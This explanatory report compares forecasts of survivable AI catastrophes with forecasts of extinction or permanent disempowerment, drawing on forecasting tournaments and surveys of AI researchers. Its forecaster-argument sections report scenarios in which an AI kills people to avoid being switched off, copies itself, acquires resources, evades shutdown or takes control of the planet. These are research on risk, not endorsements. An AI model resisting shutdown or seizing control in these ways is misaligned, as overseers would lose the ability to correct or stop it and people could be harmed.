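# How expected harm from AI divides between disasters humanity survives and losses it cannot reverse

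## What is a survivable AI disaster, and what makes a harm irreversible?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm on very different scales. Fraudsters use it to clone a voice and empty a bank account, and hiring software wrongly rejects applicants. Some researchers fear that AI could cause human extinction, or leave people alive but with no further say in their own future. Accidents, attacks and wars involving AI fall between these extremes. They might kill dozens of people or hundreds of millions, but humanity would survive.

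A common way to compare such different dangers is by expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Adding this up over every outcome gives the total expected harm. Disasters that humanity survives may contribute most of the total because they are more likely, or irreversible outcomes may because so much more is lost in them. Studies of AI risk draw the line between the two in different places, so the terms need careful definition.

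### Where the distinction came from

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the idea that humanity might end through natural causes to the nineteenth century, after the zoologist Georges Cuvier had shown from mammoth and mastodon bones that species can die out. Scientists did not agree on anything that could plausibly kill everyone until the second half of the twentieth century, the era of nuclear weapons.

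In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom graded dangers by scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly each person would fare) and probability. His two main grades of intensity were "endurable" harms, which people can recover from or find ways to cope with, and "terminal" harms, which kill their victims or cripple them for good. He called a risk that is both global and terminal an existential risk, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

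Whether a disaster is survivable depends on whose survival we mean. Humanity can endure a genocide that is terminal for the people it targets. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as endurable global risks because humanity could eventually recover. A survivable disaster is therefore one that the species survives, even though people die in it.

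Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They set no exact threshold. An event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify, one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would, and the range between is left vague. By that measure there have been many global catastrophes, including the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars. Existential risks are a subset, which the two editors treat as distinct because no one could learn from the first such disaster.

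Later work kept the distinction but broadened the existential side. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists four classes of existential risk: humanity goes extinct prematurely, or it survives but stagnates permanently, develops in a hopelessly flawed way, or does well for a time and then ruins its prospects. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and names three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Even a terrible new dark age would not meet Ord's definition if it eventually ended.

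In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what the notion of existential catastrophe amounts to, and asks, for instance, whether it should refer to a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. A disaster could reduce expected value without reducing potential if it left every good future possible but made all of them much less likely.

### Four classes of outcome

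For the purpose of adding up harm from AI, it helps to sort outcomes into four classes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) mentions privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud as harms that already affect people daily. Each case is small, but there can be a great many of them.

The next category is disasters short of global catastrophe, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or an error in an AI-run industrial system. The lower bound is a matter of choice, but a convenient one is the lowest threshold in the main forecasts, which is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from one event.

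Most forecasters now define a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which at today's population means more than 800 million deaths. The 2008 threshold of 10 million deaths was far lower, equal to about one in 800 people alive today. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, so it would count as a disaster short of global catastrophe. The third class consists of events that exceed the 10% threshold but that humanity survives and recovers from.

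The last class is the irreversible tail, the rare outcomes from which humanity never recovers. It includes extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their collective future. Ord's civilisational collapse with no recovery also belongs here, because the survivors would have lost control of their future. Any disaster outside the tail counts as survivable, whatever its size.

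### What stops humanity from recovering

The size of a harm does not determine whether it can be reversed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review by an international group of experts, points to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without bringing down the internet. An AI system that copied itself from machine to machine might likewise be impossible to remove and still do limited damage.

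*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a more exact test. Humanity can recover from a catastrophe if three conditions all hold: people survive it, enough of civilisation lasts or can be rebuilt, and people keep or can regain real influence over where civilisation goes. The rebuilt civilisation does not have to look like the present one.

They also set out the steps by which an accident or an attack could lead to irreversible loss. A dangerous process involving AI has effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then whatever might have preserved or restored humanity fails too. Each step needs its own evidence, and good evidence for the early steps is only weak evidence for the last. The last step is especially hard to establish for extinction. People live far apart and in very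 different circumstances, and some of them could adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none would. Permanent disempowerment doesn't require this chain of events, because it could come about through gradual delegation without an acute disaster.

The term "loss of control" is used for both survivable and irreversible AI disasters. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions. The one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for people regaining control later. Those in the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, describe a situation with no clear path back. Stix and colleagues propose grading these events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. A "deviation" is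 fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps only with great effort. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with extinction as their example. They left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, so even their worst category covers only some of the irreversible outcomes.

Nobody can ever observe that humanity will never recover from a disaster, because that claim also covers all future time. A referee could in principle count the dead five years later, which may be one reason forecasting questions tend to use death tolls, even though permanence defines the tail.

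### The thresholds in the main studies

Most of the numbers on AI catastrophe come from four exercises, two of them run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The first was the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose AI results were written up by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The second is its current panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public about AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's survey on catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues ran the third, a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings, see one another's reasons and then revise. The fourth, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), surveyed researchers who had published in the field.

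| Source | What counts | Where it falls among the four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | An AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | The lower edge of disasters short of global catastrophe |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation | Anywhere from a disaster short of global catastrophe upwards |
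| Hadshar on the 2022 tournament; Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | More than 10% of people die within five years | The lower edge of global catastrophe |
| Hadshar on the 2022 tournament | Human population below 5,000 | Extinction, with a small allowance for survivors |
| Grace and colleagues | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | The whole irreversible tail |

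Studies use "catastrophe" and "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes. In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" starts at a million deaths, while a global catastrophe in the tournament means at least 800 million. One study sets its threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion, and another at a million deaths or $100 billion, so a cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would meet both.

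Saeri and colleagues use a five-level scale. In the slides *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps*, the lowest level is at most minor injuries and less than $10,000 lost. They concede that the anchors at a given level may not match one another, and that "authoritarian lock-in", which counts as catastrophic on their scale, may be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. If such a lock-in were permanent, it would belong in the irreversible tail. A single label in that study can therefore cover events from three of the four classes.

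The two thresholds at the top of the scale also differ. A world in which eight billion people live under the permanent control of machines would meet the threshold used by Grace and colleagues but not the tournament's. And because the survey question combines extinction and disempowerment, readers cannot tell how much of a respondent's probability belongs to each.

### How a rarer outcome can contribute more

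Risk analysts have long multiplied probability by size. Baum (2009), reviewing Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, called this the general definition of risk and drew the consequence that even an improbable global catastrophe may be a substantial risk. In symbols, with p for the probability of an outcome and h for its harm:

expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

In an invented case, there are two possible disasters, of which at most one will happen. The first has a 10% chance and would kill 1 million people, so it contributes 100,000 expected deaths. The second has a 0.1% chance and would kill 1 billion, so it contributes 1 million. The second accounts for about 91% of the total because it is a thousand times larger but only a hundred times less likely. If its chance were 0.005%, it would contribute 50,000 expected deaths, and the first disaster would account for two thirds of the new total.

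Forecasters usually give an exceedance probability, the chance that harm reaches *at least* a certain size, rather than the chance of an exact death toll. In the original version of the invented case, the chance of at least 1 billion deaths is 0.1%, and the chance of at least 1 million is 10.1%, because it includes the larger disaster. The probability of harm between two thresholds is the difference between their exceedance probabilities, so the chance of the smaller disaster alone is 10.1% minus 0.1%, or 10%. Similarly, a real forecast of the probability that more than 10% of people die normally includes the cases in which everyone dies, so the chance of a global catastrophe that humanity survives is lower than the stated probability.

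Expected harm is the area under a curve of exceedance probability against size. Here the first million deaths have a 10.1% chance, which contributes 101,000 expected deaths, and the next 999 million have a 0.1% chance, which contributes 999,000. The sum is 1.1 million, as before. Multiplying the threshold of 1 million by its probability of 10.1% would give only 101,000 and miss nine tenths of the harm, because a threshold marks where a class begins and much of the damage can lie far above it.

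### Median and mean

The method used to combine different people's forecasts also affects the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports both the median (the middle answer) and the mean (the average) for one version of the question that Grace and colleagues put to researchers in 2023. Among 1,321 answers, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers.

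Expected harm is therefore more than three times as high when calculated from the mean as from the median. One reason to use the mean is that expected harm is proportional to probability, so the mean probability gives the mean of everyone's expected harm. But a few careless or extreme answers can change the mean a lot while barely affecting the median. The 2022 tournament's organisers chose medians.

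Subtracting the median forecast for extinction from the median forecast for catastrophe can misstate the chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 12%, and the chance of extinction, in the same order, at 1%, 1% and 11%. Subtracting the medians, 10% and 1%, gives 9% for a survivable catastrophe, but the median of the forecasters' individual differences (1%, 9% and 1%) is 1%. Means do not have this problem. A survivable share calculated from published medians is at best an approximation.

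### Three inputs

How expected harm divides between survivable disasters and irreversible losses depends on the probability of each outcome, its size, and the weight one gives to the future.

The probabilities are judgements, since nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to count frequencies. Bostrom's 2002 example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was physically impossible, but it was still a risk given what was known then, because people can only act on the knowledge they have.

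Measuring the size of a harm, even in deaths, requires a choice about how much weight to give future people. The size can be written as the loss to people alive now, plus w times the loss to everyone who would have lived later. A present-focused weighting sets w at or near zero, while a long-run weighting sets it at or near one, so that a life in the distant future counts about as much as a life today. Most later generations still get to live after a disaster from which humanity recovers, but none do after extinction, which is the root of the moral argument for treating extinction as far worse than catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote in 2008 that the difference in badness between the two depends "very sensitively" on how much weight possible future people receive. Two people who agree on every probability and every death toll can still disagree about where most of the expected harm lies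 if only one of them sets w at zero.

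## What did forecasters say when asked about AI catastrophe and AI extinction separately?

Dividing expected harm between survivable disasters and extinction requires a probability for each, preferably from the same people. The main source for both is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants separately forecast the chances of a global catastrophe and of extinction caused by AI, for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

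### How the tournament worked

There were 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar swaps these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there cannot have been only 80. The superforecasters had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about topics such as elections, protests and the price of gold, usually over a year or two. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the others in nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. The experts were willing to give months to the project, and the organisers do not present them as a random sample of their fields.

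Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in a podcast interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them in separate teams of superforecasters and of experts, and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. Next they combined the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

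At every stage, people had to explain their forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments were most useful, and the winners received cash. The teams also wrote "rationales", summaries of the main arguments their members had made in each direction. All this writing came to more than five million words. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on topics such as AI spending.

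### Reciprocal scoring

The organisers could reward accuracy on the short-range questions, and they set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people can expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. This doesn't work for questions about 2100, because hardly anyone would make an effort now for a small payment in 78 years, and nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction.

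To get around this, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends also testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. The tournament used a method of this kind called reciprocal scoring. For each long-range question, participants first gave their own probability, which did not affect their payment. They then predicted the answers of the superforecasters and of experts in that field. The organisers compared these predictions with those groups' actual answers, which participants could not see, and gave higher scores to people who came closer.

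Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%, but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5% and the AI experts to say 4%. The groups' final medians were 0.38% and 3%, so this person would score well, and their own 5% forecast would not affect the score.

The method depends on whose answers people are asked to predict. People predicting what a random passer-by in New York thinks about a complicated question might say 50%, because they expect the passer-by to say that. If the group is careful and well informed, a good way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer oneself. Karger and colleagues tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions that could be checked. A third forecast without any reward, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups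 were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one. This is decent evidence that the method makes people try harder, though nobody can yet run the same test on forecasts for 2100.

### The forecasts

The table gives the median of the participants' own probabilities at the end of the tournament, as Hadshar reports them.

| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
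| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters and experts both thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe at every date. Their estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of nearly six for catastrophe and about eight for extinction. The gap was far wider for extinction by 2030, where the superforecasters' median was one in a million and the experts' was one in 5,000.

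The two groups also differed over timing. About a third of the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe by 2100 falls before 2050, but only about 8% of their probability of extinction does. The AI experts' shares are similar to each other, at 42% for catastrophe and 37% for extinction. These shares are approximate because they compare medians, but they suggest that the superforecasters saw extinction as mainly a risk for the second half of the century, while the experts expected both risks to grow at a similar pace.

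The people who did best on reciprocal scoring gave lower probabilities than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) gave median probabilities of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts gave 3% and 0.24%, and their extinction figure was less than a tenth of that for AI experts as a whole. If people who are better at predicting others' views are also more accurate about the distant future, these lower numbers deserve more weight.

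There are reasons for caution, however. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters as a group scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so some of their advantage may just be familiarity. On the short-range questions that have since come due, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

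### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups' forecasts closer, and on extinction from AI by 2100 it partly did. The experts' median fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

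Persuasion may not have caused even this. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news during those months, such as growing attention to AI safety, might have reassured the experts, and that many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in the journal version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side materially changed the other's views.

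Some of the exchanges Karger read suggest why. An expert might cite the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Other discussions went better, usually when someone pointed out a fact the other person had overlooked.

### If human-level AI arrives by 2070

Superforecasters might have given low numbers only because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive in time. A survey after the tournament allows a rough check, because it asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that changes the world as profoundly. A second version assumed "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak. The medians come from 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23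 AI experts.

| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The figures in the first row differ from those in the main table because only some participants answered the survey. According to Hadshar, the table shows that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed AGI. But the wording may account for part of the rise. The conditional question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction and did not say that AI had to cause it. In the main tournament, the median estimates for extinction by 2100 from *any* cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds, the same as the figures that assume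 AGI. If respondents took the question literally, assuming AGI may have changed their estimates very little.

The superforecasters mostly expected powerful AI this century and thought humanity would survive it, so doubts about whether AGI would arrive cannot be the main reason for their low risk estimates. Even if AGI arrived by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which the tournament defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, not very far from the experts' 2046.

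### Would a catastrophe go on to kill everyone?

Many of the teams' arguments apply to both catastrophe and extinction. Forecasters disagreed about whether progress would continue, whether regulation would work, and whether people would ever give AI control over anything as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Some thought a human would always be involved in such decisions. Others replied that armed forces want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, which gives them a reason to hand decisions to AI. Forecasters also discussed ways AI could cause mass death, including engineered pathogens, nuclear war and the breakdown of supply chains. A few doubted that AI could kill even 10% of people, given the logistics.

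Extinction would require the deaths to continue until almost nobody was left, and the most common argument against it was that this is extremely hard to do. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who need nothing from the rest of the world. Either group alone is larger than the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 people. Pathogens and nuclear weapons could devastate cities, but each remaining isolated group would be harder to reach than the last.

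Forecasters also questioned why an AI system would try to kill everyone. If it attacked people to avoid being switched off, it would probably target those able to switch it off. Villagers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea would be no threat to it, just as raccoons are no threat to us, and we have not tried to exterminate raccoons. An AI system that needed raw materials might find far more of them in space than on Earth.

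People could also resist. An AI system that needed its own chips, mines and robot factories would take time to get control of them. One team expected that some or all of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan would use their armed forces to stop it during that period. AI could help the defenders, for instance by designing countermeasures to a biological weapon, although mass-producing a vaccine would still take time.

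Other forecasters answered that an AI system might kill people without targeting them, by destroying something all humans depend on while pursuing another goal. Their examples were removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, cooling the planet to suit computers, and turning the Earth's matter into computing hardware. Living somewhere remote would not protect people from the loss of a breathable atmosphere. Rival AI systems might also wipe people out while fighting each other. These scenarios assume that an AI system could re-engineer a planet and that people would have failed to stop it long before then. Forecasters who took them seriously argued that AGI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet.

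Another argument for higher numbers was that an AI system, or a careless developer, may need to succeed only once, so humanity's defences would have to hold against repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%. But the attempts would not be independent, because survivors would learn from a failed attack and could shut down the systems behind it. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether people could still fight back after the first disaster.

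The remote-population argument seems strongest when applied to the more familiar dangers, a pandemic or a nuclear war involving AI, and weakest when applied to an AI system that has already taken over. It also concerns only whether people survive. The tournament had no question about permanent loss of control, but one reader of Hadshar's post guessed that the forecasters' answers would have fallen between those for extinction and those for catastrophe.

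### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. Participants had dozens of questions to consider, and several complained afterwards that others had made little effort. The institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, usually with a neutral moderator.

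The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Most of them were recruited through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

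The sceptics first read a set of essays making the case for concern. Everyone then debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where both had to summarise the other's view. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk between now and 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into quick forecasting questions and chose four for longer study.

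The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than most philosophers do, as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years in which the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year. A large and productive population living permanently under AI control would not count.

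Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the public and political response to AI after GPT-4's release rather than anything the sceptics had said. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%). By then each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap.

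The participants also answered two broader questions, and their medians for all three are below.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes any of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics thought a disaster that killed most of humanity was about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, which fits the tournament's arguments about remote survivors and recovery. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the two groups as closer on the disaster question. This is true in relative terms, since the concerned group's estimate was 32 times the sceptics' for the disaster and about 170 times for existential catastrophe. But the gap in percentage points was wider for the disaster, at 31 compared with about 20. The two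 groups therefore also disagree about whether AI will kill billions of people this century, and whether a few people would survive is only a small part of their disagreement.

The concerned group and the sceptics nearly agreed on the last question, which covered extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in population because an AI system pursued the wrong goals, and a drop in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. This question changed both the range of harms and the length of time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the agreement. The length of time must matter a good deal, though, because the concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole thousand years. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100.

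Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that an AI system would need strong physical abilities before it could do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would always require people.

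The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult for a very advanced system. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that many other large mammals died out after humans reached their continents.

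None of the cruxes was likely to settle the disagreement soon. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The average reduction is small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave it roughly a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1% if it happened.

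### Later panels

The collaboration had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so its medians are weak evidence of what experts or forecasters in general believe. The institute's 2026 panel is larger and has again answered the question about 10% of people dying, but its published survey on catastrophe includes no higher threshold. The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues covers extinction but combines it with permanent disempowerment. No later panel appears to have repeated the tournament's separate question on extinction. The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

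## What do AI researchers mean by an "extremely bad" outcome?

The 2022 tournament separated extinction from other catastrophes, but only about 30 AI experts answered its questions on AI. Far more AI researchers have answered the surveys that Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research organisation. None of these surveys included a question about extinction alone, so the results depend on which other outcomes respondents considered equally bad.

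AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the newest published answers date from October 2023. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent human researchers' views.

Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions are too different for a comparison to show a trend, but the 2023 figures are best read as a record of what researchers thought in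 the year after ChatGPT's release.

### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

One question has appeared in every published survey. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", such as a rapid rise in human flourishing, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The three in between were good on balance, roughly neutral and "on balance bad".

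The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used almost the same question in a poll of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad long-run result at about one in three. The worst category in that poll was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". AI Impacts' label is easier for outsiders to understand, but it replaces a term that philosophers had at least tried to define with a single example.

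The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A similar survey of 524 researchers in 2019, which Grace and colleagues cite, had a median of 2%. The median was the same in 2016 and 2022, but the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% to 9%, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). The mean fell from 14% among 559 respondents in 2022 to 9% among 2,704 in 2023.

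### Why the label does not isolate extinction

The label gives extinction only as an example ("e.g.") of an extremely bad outcome. One respondent might have counted only extinction, while another might have included a permanent worldwide dictatorship or a war that kills half of humanity. If both answered 5%, their answers would look identical in the results.

AI Impacts tried to check this in 2022 by adding two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians were 5% and 10%, close to the 5% for "extremely bad". AI Impacts guessed that much of the probability respondents gave to the worst category was for disasters on the scale of extinction.

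This is weak evidence, because people can give the same number for different events, especially if they favour round numbers. The means also differed in 2023, when respondents gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment. One would expect the reverse, because the "extremely bad" category seems broader and the question about it assumes that very powerful AI will exist. Some respondents may not have considered disempowerment extremely bad, but the format of the questions is a likelier reason. Respondents judged extinction or disempowerment alone, whereas they rated "extremely bad" outcomes by dividing 100% among five outcomes and so had to leave room for the other four.

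The newer phrase is also ambiguous. AI Impacts deliberately combined extinction with disempowerment to include futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people were still alive. Grace writes in the FAQ that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "similarly" severe meant, and they might have disagreed about whether a comfortable life under the permanent control of machines counted.

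Many later accounts mention extinction but leave out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines in January 2024 that gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the researchers' average "extinction risk" within 100 years as 14.4%, although that question also covered disempowerment. If respondents assigned half of their probability to futures in which people survive, both figures are double their estimates of extinction risk.

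### The three questions on extinction or disempowerment

By 2023 the newer question had three versions, and AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of them. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named extinction or similar disempowerment as the outcome. The table shows how they differed in cause or period, with results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Version | Wording that sets it apart | 2022 | 2023 |
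|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances causing" the outcome | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the outcome | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| 100-year | The general wording, plus "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

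Respondents disagreed widely. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%.

The mean for the next 100 years was 1.8 percentage points lower than the mean for all time, or about nine tenths of it. Different people answered the two versions of the question, and chance could explain a gap this small, but at face value the means suggest that researchers expected most of the danger to come within a century.

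The audience at a Harvard event has since answered a version of the general question, giving a mean of 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They had chosen to attend an event on the subject, they picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and their version added a parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded". They also answered more than two years later, after much further progress in AI.

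Kauk asked 241 language models the question in its original wording, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people have written, including published polls of experts, so their agreement adds little independent evidence about the risk.

### Why did the narrower question get the higher answer?

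In 2022 the median answer was 10% to the control question and 5% to the general one. The control question should have received lower answers, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could bring about extinction or disempowerment. People could also use AI to cause either outcome deliberately, for example by having an obedient system design a weapon.

No respondent saw more than one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The people who received the control question might have been more worried by chance. This is a reasonable explanation, since the groups had only 149 and 162 respondents in 2022. Their means differed by 4.8 percentage points, and the published spread of answers implies that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the wording made no difference.

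However, the same pattern appeared in 2023, in groups of 1,321 and 661 respondents. The gap between the means was smaller, at 3.2 points, but a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the wording probably changed people's answers. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to picture, and people often judge a detailed story more likely than the broader event that includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have thought the control question was about how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

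The medians make the difference look larger than it was. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the general question, and 51% did on the control question. People tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom anything in between, so the median doubled from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% went from just under half to just over half.

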